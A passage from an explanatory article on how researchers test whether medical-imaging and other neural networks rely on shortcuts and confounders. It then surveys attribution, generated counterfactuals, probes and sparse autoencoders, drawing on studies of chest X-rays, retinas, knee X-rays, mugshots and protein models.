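*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from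 the NIH alone.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right about more than 99.9 per cent of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. But the token wasn't necessary, because most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source.

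A network's ability to detect the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia network relied on it. Zech and colleagues tested this by assembling five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every dataset 5 per cent of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals differed. When the rate was 5 per cent at both hospitals, the network trained on that dataset had an AUC of 0.739 on held-out patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the held-out patients and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana patients.

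This is strong evidence, because the researchers changed how useful the shortcut was and kept the rest as constant as they could. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the rise on the other two hospitals' patients is well beyond chance. The balanced network's result is also encouraging, because what it had learned carried over to Indiana, even though it scored lower without the shortcut.

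### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all the others from another, so any difference between the sources perfectly separated the two groups of images. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH X-rays. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. A second dataset, with both kinds of image from the Valencia region, produced a similar drop.

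They then swapped the left-or-right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. To check whether pasting alone caused these changes, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. At most four had as large an effect.

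The networks in these two studies are dated, but newer ones have related problems. *RoentMod* presents a program that adds the signs of one disease to a normal chest X-ray. Existing models, including large general-purpose ones, gave the altered images higher scores for other diseases too. Since lung diseases often occur together, these higher scores may be reasonable guesses about a patient, but they make a high score for one disease poor evidence that the image shows that particular disease.

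### Race in chest X-rays

A patient's race has proved the hardest signal to trace. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, and they also did well at hospitals that had contributed no training data. Radiologists had generally thought the task nearly impossible.

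Gichoya and colleagues tried to explain the result by measuring how well each likely cue predicted race on its own. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the bones' brightness from the images left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. In most cases, one ninth of an image predicted race nearly as well as the whole image.

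They concluded that the networks were not relying on stand-ins for race, but their evidence rules out only the cues they measured. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that part of the signal depends on how technicians take and process the images.

One such setting is the direction of the beam, which often runs from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that 75.9 per cent of the X-rays of White patients were taken from front to back, compared with 68.9 per cent for Black patients. A model given only the direction would have an AUC of about 0.535 for telling the two groups apart. The direction alone therefore explains very little, although many such small differences could add up.

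The same study used generated images to show what changes as a network's "Black" score rises. The bones stood out more, the collarbones sat lower, and the volume of the upper lungs changed. The experts who reviewed these features warned that, although they look anatomical, social and behavioural differences between the groups could be responsible for them.

More recent work leans towards non-biological explanations. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses a program to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ, concludes that non-biological confounders account for most of the networks' success. Such a comparison is good at finding cues that a network could use, but showing which ones it does use takes a further experiment.

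*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for heart ultrasound. Networks that predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos stayed accurate at other institutions, but those that predicted race did not. Hearts are known to change with age and differ between the sexes, while standard heart measurements hardly vary with race. For chest X-rays, the signal is certainly real, but its source is still disputed and may be a mixture of many weak cues.

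It is also unclear how much this matters for diagnosis. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained networks to detect disease and found that a simple predictor could read race from their internal activity with an AUC of only about 0.64. They also cite earlier work in which networks trained for diagnosis carried about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that diagnostic training did little to make the networks exploit race.

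### Beer, pain and knees

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks on a deliberately nonsensical task, predicting from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

Differences between clinics and between X-ray machines explain some of this. When the researchers removed such cues, the networks used others, a problem that Hill calls "pernicious" in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

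The knees may still have contained some information about beer drinking. Men and women differ in how much beer they drink and in the size of their bones, so sex, age or weight may explain some of the association. If so, a questionnaire on sex, age and weight would have revealed at least as much about beer drinking as the network did.

Knee X-rays also provide a case in which a hidden signal proved useful. Doctors grade them for visible damage on a standard scale, but the grades don't fully account for how much pain patients feel, or for why some racial groups report more pain than others. Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network on patients' reports of pain instead of doctors' grades, and its predictions accounted for some of the pain that the grades had missed. Glocker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*,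 call this finding remarkable and say it could help reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain.

A network that predicts knee pain has to pass the same tests as one that predicts beer drinking. The pain result is easier to believe because damage inside a knee can hurt, whereas beer leaves no obvious trace there. That is a reason to expect a signal, but it doesn't prove that the network found the right one. If the clinics with the most painful knees also used a particular machine, the network could predict pain by detecting which machine was used.

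### Practical tests

The most familiar test is to try the model at a new site, such as another hospital. A large drop in performance is a warning that the model may rely on a shortcut, though it may also mean that the new hospital has different patients or labels them differently. Steady performance does not rule out a shortcut, because some shortcuts exist everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that detects the tube will work at any hospital where patients have already been treated, but will miss the patients who still need treatment. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so either could also serve as a shortcut there. The best new site is one where the suspected cue is absent or goes with the opposite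 diagnosis.

Comparing matched groups often reveals more and may need no new data. In the example of the two hospitals, the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.5 when each hospital is analyzed separately. Lotfinia and colleagues had a similar reason to separate the two hospitals in their study that recorded patients' race. All 552 of the Hispanic test patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients came from the other, so comparing races across the whole dataset would partly have compared hospitals. Within each hospital, none of the 117 models differed significantly between races in how well it ranked patients. But the rate of false alarms differed between races for 107 of the models at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays, and for 54 at the other.

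Researchers can match only on what someone has recorded. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues discovered the difference in equipment only afterwards.

Changing the comparison group can also help. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes a version of its test set in which other kinds of pneumonia count as positive alongside COVID-19. If a COVID-19 model does just as well on this version, it is probably detecting pneumonia in general.

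A third approach is to remove the suspected cue and see what changes. Sutariya and Petersen tried two ways of restricting chest X-rays to the lungs. At an outside hospital, blacking out everything else reduced the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.566, but it also reduced the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs reduced the AUC for race to 0.593 and left the AUC for diagnosis almost unchanged at 0.738. At the original hospital, neither method changed the AUC for race much, so a researcher who tested only there would have missed the benefit of cropping.

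The reverse experiment covers the part of the image that should matter. If a network can still diagnose lung disease with the lungs hidden, it must be using something else. Sourget and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, covered different parts of chest X-rays and found strong evidence of shortcuts. They found no such evidence when they used the same method for glaucoma, an eye disease, but they warn that a network may still use the wrong feature within the right region. Attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, have the same limitation.

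Hill and colleagues' experiment suggests that more researchers could test their datasets by also training the same kind of network on an outcome that the images should not be able to predict. Its score indicates how well a network can predict from shortcuts and confounders in the dataset. If a network predicts beer drinking with an AUC of 0.73, then an AUC of 0.73 for a proposed new sign of disease in the same X-rays is weak evidence for that sign. A low score for beer drinking is less informative, because a shortcut may be linked to the disease but not to beer.

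The easiest test is to compare the model with a simple baseline that receives only the suspected shortcuts. For the retinal photographs, the baseline could be a model given the clinic, the type of camera and the patient's age, but not the image. Zech and colleagues added a baseline of this kind after outside reviewers had read their analysis. It ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital, and its AUC was 0.861. The network's AUC of 0.931 looks much less impressive compared with that figure than with the 0.5 of random guessing.

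## Finding which parts of the data carry the pattern

Suppose a network can tell men's retinas from women's, and its success survives the checks for chance, leakage and shortcuts. Scientists then know that the retinas differ, but not where the difference is or what it looks like. They have two main ways to find out. *Attribution* scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the model's output. In a *generated comparison*, a second program alters an image until the prediction changes, and people describe how the altered image differs from the original.

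### Gradients and Shapley values

Let f(x) be the "male" score that a network gives to a photograph x with pixels x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>. The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub>, which is the rate at which the score changes as pixel i gets brighter and the other pixels stay the same. For small changes δ<sub>i</sub> to the pixels,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ<sub>i</sub> (∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub>) δ<sub>i</sub>

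A computer can find all the gradients in a single pass through the network, so this method takes little computation. Colouring each pixel by the size of its gradient gives a heat map. Some versions multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, so that a pixel counts for more if it is both influential and bright.

Gradients can mislead because they measure only the effects of tiny changes. Suppose the score is a + b, capped at 1, where a and b measure two features of the retina. If a photograph has a = 1 and b = 1, changing either feature slightly leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though the score would be 0 if both features were absent.

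Shapley values avoid this problem by removing whole inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its partners. Let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. This amounts to adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when i arrives. In the example, whichever feature comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

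The number of sets doubles with each added input. Twenty regions of a photograph give about a million sets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of the sets. Researchers must also decide what "removing" an input means, because a photograph can't have missing pixels. They might substitute the pixel's average value, or a value that fits the rest of the image, and the choice can change the result.

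Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, survey several other methods. One of them, LIME, fits a linear model to the network's outputs near a single example. Under one natural definition, a set of pixels is relevant if randomising all the others barely changes the score. They cite a proof that finding a small relevant set is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that always works. Practical attribution methods are therefore approximations, and they can disagree.

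### What the maps of the retina suggested

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps for each trait they predicted from retinal photographs. They shuffled together 100 maps per trait and showed them to three ophthalmologists without saying which trait each map was for. The doctors ticked the features that each map highlighted. The table gives the percentage of maps on which they agreed.

| Trait | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nothing specific |
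|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 98 | 14 | 54 |
| Age | 95 | 33 | 38 |
| Smoking | 91 | 25 | 38 |
| Sex | 71 | 78 | 50 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 29 | 5 | 97 |
| Body-mass index | 1 | 6 | 99 |

For predictions of sex, the maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the disc could be highlighted because it differs between men and women in size, colour, shape or the sharpness of its edge.

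The maps also call for caution because they came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate, so they don't show what the network with an AUC of 0.97 was using. The results for blood pressure are odd too. Systolic and diastolic pressure, the higher and lower readings of one measurement, tend to rise and fall together. The main network predicted them about equally well, accounting for 36 and 32 per cent of the variation between patients. Yet the maps for systolic pressure nearly always highlighted vessels, while those for diastolic pressure were mostly uniform or highlighted the border of the image. Poplin and colleagues suggest that some signals may be spread over the photograph. Another possibility is that the smaller networks had found different cues for the two pressures.

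### Turning the hints into measurements

Delavari and colleagues used such maps to generate ideas, which they then tested on new photographs. They fitted a network to photographs of healthy eyes only, so that it could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. Trained on just 3,306 photographs, it reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on held-out photographs from two sources. An identical network fitted to shuffled labels did no better than chance.

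They then used two kinds of picture to see what the network responded to. Gradient-based heat maps mostly highlighted the disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea. The second kind were photographs that a program had altered to raise the network's "male" or "female" output. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels and had discs with sharper edges, while the discs in the "female" versions faded.

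The researchers used these pictures to write 14 measurable hypotheses, such as "the area around the disc is darker in men" and "men's vessels have more branches". They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, then chose nine that showed a significant difference and tested them on another 400. The effect size in the table is the difference between the averages for men and women, divided by the typical spread within each sex.

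| Feature | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching points and ends of vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Brightness around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Vessel cover, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Area of the disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
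| Vessel cover, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | no |
| Size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | no |
| Vessel cover, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |

All nine effects shrank. This is to be expected, because only large gaps are significant in a sample of 100, and gaps that chance has exaggerated are the most likely to reach significance. Without the second round, the researchers would have reported four differences that probably don't exist or are too small to matter, and exaggerated the other five.

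The surviving differences are small. If the measurements follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.30 means a randomly chosen man has more branching points than a randomly chosen woman about 58 times in 100. The tests also treated each eye as independent, but the 500 photographs came from only 367 patients, so the evidence is a little weaker than it appears. Vessel length and vessel cover only narrowly passed the tests, and a stricter analysis might have removed them.

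Delavari and colleagues then spent about 15 minutes teaching the features to the 26 ophthalmologists and to 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person saw pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and had to pick the man's. The doctors improved from 52 to 66 per cent, and so did the others. Because the task uses such pairs, these percentages can be compared directly with an AUC. After the training, people did about as well as the small network but much worse than the large one, which had an AUC of 0.97.

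The training also included 50 practice pairs with the right answers. No group had the practice without the descriptions, so some of the improvement may have come from cues that people picked up for themselves. The study also did not check whether the network's output depended on the five features. It showed that the features differ between men and women, but the network may have relied on something else.

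### Later results on the retina

In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the original result on sex. Several groups have since done so, usually with lower accuracy. One of these groups, Munk and colleagues, reached an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina's layers, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. Finding the difference between the sexes with a second instrument supports the view that it lies in the eye itself, and the higher AUC suggests that part of it lies in the retina's depth, which a photograph records poorly.

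Nobody has fully described how men's and women's retinas differ. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still call the features that let neural networks tell them apart elusive. They use a simple statistical model that combines 42 measurements chosen by people, such as the angles of the main vessels and the colours around the optic disc. It correctly identifies the sex of 80.4 per cent of people over 40. In their data, women have more oval discs, vessels that run closer to the fovea, and a greener area around the disc. They have also found that eyes with more "masculine" features tend to be longer from front to back in both sexes, so some of the visible differences might be consequences of the eye's length.

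*The German National Cohort* (Roa, Beuse and colleagues, 2026) measured vessels and discs in 48,460 people. The differences between the sexes were statistically significant but small, and women had slightly denser vessels. The study measured density only in a ring around the disc, so this result doesn't directly contradict the finding that men's vessels are longer and have more branches. But it doesn't support the simple summary that men have more prominent vessels.

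The pattern may have a separate explanation in diseased eyes. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict sex from photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. The maps highlighted the macula, the central part of the retina, in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that diabetes may threaten different parts of the retina in each sex, but they have not yet tested this. Because each map showed the evidence for the sex the network had predicted, a single difference, such as a more prominent disc in men, could also explain why the disc was highlighted in men's maps but not in women's.

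### Generating the comparison

Heat maps show people where to look in an image, but they still have to guess what to look for. A generated comparison shows the same image with and without the relevant change. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls any image that changes the classification a counterfactual explanation of the original, and considers it better the closer it is to the original. The program searches for the image x′ closest to the original x for which the classifier's output f(x′) reaches a chosen score.

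If the program can change any pixel, it often finds a speckle that changes the network's output but is too faint for people to see. Researchers therefore usually add a *generator*, a network fitted to produce realistic images. The generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z), and small changes to z produce similar images. The program then searches for a list z′ whose image G(z′) gets the chosen score and still resembles the original. Every candidate should look like a real retina or face, so people are more likely to recognise what changed.

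### The judges and the mugshots

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used this method to get from prediction to named features. They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. The judges jailed 23 per cent of defendants.

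The researchers fitted one model to court records and another to mugshots. Together, the two models predicted the judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.780, and the mugshot model alone had an AUC of 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5, so the mugshot model alone achieved 45 per cent of the combined model's gain over guessing (0.125 of 0.280). Its share was 27 per cent when measured by variation in the decisions, of which it accounted for 3 per cent and the combined model for 11 per cent.

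Both figures are shares of what the models could predict, and most of the variation in the judges' decisions remained unpredictable. The figures also include information already in the records, because a face reveals a defendant's sex and approximate age. Even so, detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions from the mugshot and the quarter with the lowest, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

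To test whether the network had only rediscovered known prejudices, the researchers had people rate the mugshots for skin tone and for traits that psychologists already knew to influence judgements, such as attractiveness and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess whom the judge would jail. These ratings and guesses, together with age, sex and race, explained 22.3 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, and sex alone explained most of that. The network still predicted the judges' decisions after the researchers had allowed for the known features, so at least some of the remaining variation reflected something new rather than noise.

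A generator then produced pairs of artificial mugshots that were as alike as possible, except that the network predicted a higher chance of jail for one. Ludwig and Mullainathan recruited people online to guess which face in each pair had the higher prediction, and told them whether they were right. At first people did little better than chance, but with practice they reached nearly 70 per cent. When asked to describe the difference, many independently said that one face looked better groomed. Ludwig and Mullainathan did not interpret the pairs themselves because researchers might see whatever they had in mind, a danger they compare to an inkblot test.

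Other participants rated real mugshots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then generated new pairs of faces that did not differ in grooming. This time people described the difference as a fuller, rounder face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced".

Both features also predicted the judges' decisions. Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and those with the heaviest faces 7 points less often than those with the least heavy. These differences persisted after the researchers controlled for demographic and known psychological features. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about them. The two features explain more of the network's predictions than any previously known feature except sex, but many other cues it uses remain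 unidentified.

The researchers had also set aside 19,009 cases, which they didn't use until a journal had accepted the article. The main findings held up in those cases too.

An association between grooming and judges' decisions doesn't prove that judges respond to grooming. Well-groomed defendants might be less likely to commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated that, if judges used the face only as a guide to risk, the face would have to predict rearrest almost twice as strongly as it did among released defendants. They tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors. They also asked volunteers to decide whom to jail based on mugshots that a program had randomly altered. The volunteers chose to jail more of the defendants whose faces the program had made less groomed or less heavy.

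Altering a photograph is more informative here than in the retina studies, because a person who judges by appearances will respond to an altered appearance. The remaining limitation is that the participants were volunteers making hypothetical decisions rather than judges making real ones.

The method is limited to concepts that people already have words for. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that it could not have produced a wholly new concept, such as gravity or probability.

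### An input that matters to the model but not to the phenomenon

Even an accurate account of what a model uses can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Stefan Haufe and colleagues, who study brain recordings, gave an example. A scientist wants to predict a signal s from two inputs. Input 1 is the signal plus noise, s + d, and input 2 is the noise d alone. The signal and the noise are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

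If input 1 is the signal s plus noise d, and input 2 is d alone, the best linear model gives input 1 a weight of 1 and input 2 a weight of −1. Its predictions are perfect because (s + d) − d = s. Someone using the weights to locate the signal would conclude that both inputs matter equally, even though input 2 contains none of the signal. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor*, because the model uses it to cancel noise.

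Haufe's correction multiplies the weights by the covariances of the inputs, which measure how the inputs vary together. Input 1 has a variance of 2, input 2 has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 1. The corrected values are

input 1: (2 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 1

input 2: (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 0

These values are the covariances between each input and the model's output. They show correctly that only input 1 varies with the signal.

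The example is simple enough that we can calculate how common attribution methods would behave. If the signal is 2 and the noise is −1, then input 1 is 1, input 2 is −1 and the prediction is 2.

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, replacing a missing input by its average | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, estimating a missing input from the other one | 1.25 | 0.75 |
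| Haufe's correction | 1 | 0 |

All four attribution methods give credit to input 2, which contains only noise. The more careful kind of Shapley value reduces this credit but doesn't eliminate it. The arithmetic is correct, because predicting the signal well requires input 2. Without it, the best prediction would miss half of the signal's variance.

Something similar could easily happen in a photograph. A network might measure how dark a vessel is by comparing it with the tissue beside it, which would correct for the brightness of the flash. A heat map would then highlight the tissue, and an anatomist could spend months looking for a sex difference there.

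Generated comparisons can avoid the problem if the generator is good. The smallest total change to the inputs that raises the prediction by 1 is to raise input 1 by ½ and lower input 2 by ½. The most plausible change, given how the inputs normally vary together, is to raise input 1 by 1 and leave input 2 alone. This matches Haufe's correction, which is a reason to prefer realistic changes to merely small ones.

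The correction describes the data, not how the model works, so it would also give a positive value to a third input that varied with the signal, even if the model ignored that input. This is a limitation, but scientists who use a model as a microscope usually want to learn about the data. A complicated network has no single set of weights to multiply, but researchers can apply the same idea by measuring a highlighted feature directly and testing whether it is associated with the target. Delavari and colleagues did this with their 14 hypotheses, and a pure suppressor would have failed their test.

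### Equally accurate models that use different features

Suppose two measurements of the retina, such as vessel length and number of branches, rise and fall together so exactly that they are the same number after rescaling. One model may put all its weight on length, another all on branches, and a third may split it equally. The three give identical predictions for every patient, but attribution would identify length as the important feature in the first model and number of branches in the second.

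Real measurements are seldom exact copies of each other. But Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that when two inputs are closely correlated, chance differences between samples can shift the weight from one to the other while the accuracy hardly changes. Neural networks can vary even more, because they start from random numbers and can combine the same pixels in many ways. Statisticians call the existence of many different models with similar accuracy the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

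The published heat maps for predicting sex from retinal photographs conflict. Poplin and colleagues' maps mainly highlighted the optic disc and the vessels, and Munk's highlighted the disc, but Korot's highlighted the fovea. The studies used different photographs and different attribution methods, so the conflict may not come from the networks. Roa and colleagues could have tested whether different networks rely on different parts of the eye, because they fitted seven network designs to the same photographs, with AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92, but they compared only accuracy. If the seven do rely on different parts, a heat map from any one of them would give a partial picture.

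A claim that "the model shows that vessels matter" may therefore mean three different things. It may mean that this particular model uses the vessels, that vessels differ between men and women, or that no model could predict as well without them. Researchers can test these by altering the vessels in the image, by measuring vessels in new patients, and by fitting new models to images with the vessels removed. The answers need not agree, as the earlier examples show:

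| Input | Does the model use it? | Is it associated with the target? | Would a new model do worse without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haufe's noise input | yes | no | yes |
| Vessel length, in the model that relies on it | yes | yes | no |
| Number of branches, in the same model | no | yes | no |

Fitting several models and comparing their maps is an easy precaution. If the maps disagree, no single one is a sound basis for a claim about the eye. Agreement is a reason to study the feature further, although all the models could still be using the same suppressor or shortcut.

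### Attribution as exploration

In *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Zednik and Boelsen (2020) defend attribution against the criticism that it proves too little. They argue that it is mainly useful to science for exploration, because it gives researchers hypotheses to start from. Sullivan had suggested that scientists could use heat maps to check whether a model is suitable. Zednik and Boelsen reply that heat maps can also reveal regularities nobody had suspected.

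They make a similar case for generated comparisons. If a program reports that a higher income would improve an applicant's credit score, the report is correct because the bank's model determines the score. But if a program finds that a lower weight would reduce a patient's predicted risk of diabetes, losing weight may still not reduce the actual risk, because the model may be wrong about the body. They call such causal inferences "insecure", but still useful. In their hypothetical example, the predicted risk falls only when the program changes both weight and sleep apnoea, a disorder of breathing during sleep. Doctors might then investigate whether excess weight leads to diabetes mainly in people who also have sleep apnoea.

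This defence is convincing for hypotheses, but Zednik and Boelsen also claim that attribution lets investigators understand what phenomenon a model represents. The suppressor example counts against that claim, because an input can receive a high score without being part of the phenomenon. Roscher and colleagues more cautiously hold that highlighted inputs become an explanation only when someone adds knowledge of the subject.

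The defence also depends on attribution producing better hypotheses than scientists would think of without it, and the retina studies don't show whether it does. Five of the 14 hypotheses from Delavari and colleagues held up, but ophthalmologists who had never seen a heat map might have done as well. Yamashita and colleagues found several sex differences by starting from ordinary clinical measurements. The mugshot study provides better evidence, because people who saw only real faces missed much of what the network had found, even when they were paid for correct guesses. In a fair test for the retina, one group of specialists would propose differences from the photographs alone and another would also use the network's heat maps. Researchers would then count how many of each group's proposals held up in new patients.

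## Reading concepts and formulas out of a model's internals

Attribution shows which parts of an input matter, but not what the network computes from them. Researchers can also study the network's internal activity, the numbers its units produce between input and output. They can search this activity for a quantity they already have in mind, split it into features without specifying them in advance, or replace part of the network with a short formula.

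### Probes

Suppose one layer of a network responds to an input with the numbers h = (h<sub>1</sub>, …, h<sub>n</sub>). A probe is a simple predictor that tries to read a chosen quantity y from them, often as a weighted sum:

ŷ = w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>h<sub>n</sub> + b

Researchers leave the network unchanged and fit only the weights w and the constant b, using examples for which they know y. If the probe predicts y well on held-out examples, the layer contains information about y. Sutariya and Petersen used a probe to read patients' race from networks trained to detect disease.

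A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, often by predicting hidden letters. *ProtTrans* (2020) describes such models, trained on up to 393 billion amino acids with no labels for the proteins' shape or function. Predictors given only the models' internal activity still classified amino acids as part of a helix, a strand or neither with 81 to 87 per cent accuracy.

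Probes became popular in research on language, where they showed that networks' activity contains information about features such as grammar and sentence length. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit this work with cataloguing a wide range of such information, but warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from it.

The main danger is that a network can contain information it doesn't use. Suppose a network has two internal numbers, h<sub>1</sub> for the length of the vessels in a retina and h<sub>2</sub> for the brightness of the photograph, and its output is 3h<sub>1</sub>. A probe with weights 0 and 1 reads the brightness perfectly, but changing the brightness wouldn't change the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that language models can encode properties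 of a sentence that their task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model relies on a property. The remedy is to remove or alter the information inside the network and check whether the output changes as expected.

A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for, because fitting it requires labelled examples. Researchers could probe a retina network for vessel length, but not for a difference between the sexes that nobody has identified. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since a weighted sum can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. A more powerful probe might find that information, but it might also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

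### Sparse autoencoders

Examining neurons one at a time requires no labels, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. This can work if only a few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap by rewriting the activity in terms of many more features. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives the example of expanding 480 neurons into 20,000 nodes. If x is the activity of a layer, the autoencoder computes a strength z<sub>j</sub> for each feature and uses these strengths to rebuild x:

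x̂ = z<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>m</sub>d<sub>m</sub> + b

Each d<sub>j</sub> is the pattern of activity that stands for feature j, and the patterns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary, and the rule for computing the strengths, to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z<sub>1</sub>| + … + |z<sub>m</sub>|)

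The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, both with an activity of 1, so x = (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild x from the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1, at a penalty of 2λ. It could also use the single pattern (0.71, 0.71) with strength 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. Both options rebuild x almost exactly, so the objective is lower for the single pattern because its penalty is smaller.

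This preference tends to make the features easier to interpret, but it is also an assumption about the network. If the network has two separate features that often occur together, the autoencoder might merge them into one.

### What sparse autoencoders found in a protein model

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, describe the aim of this work as "studying the model to study the biology". Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied the method to a small, six-layer version of the protein language model ESM-2, with 320 neurons per layer. They ran five million proteins through it and fitted autoencoders with 10,240 features to the activity of each layer.

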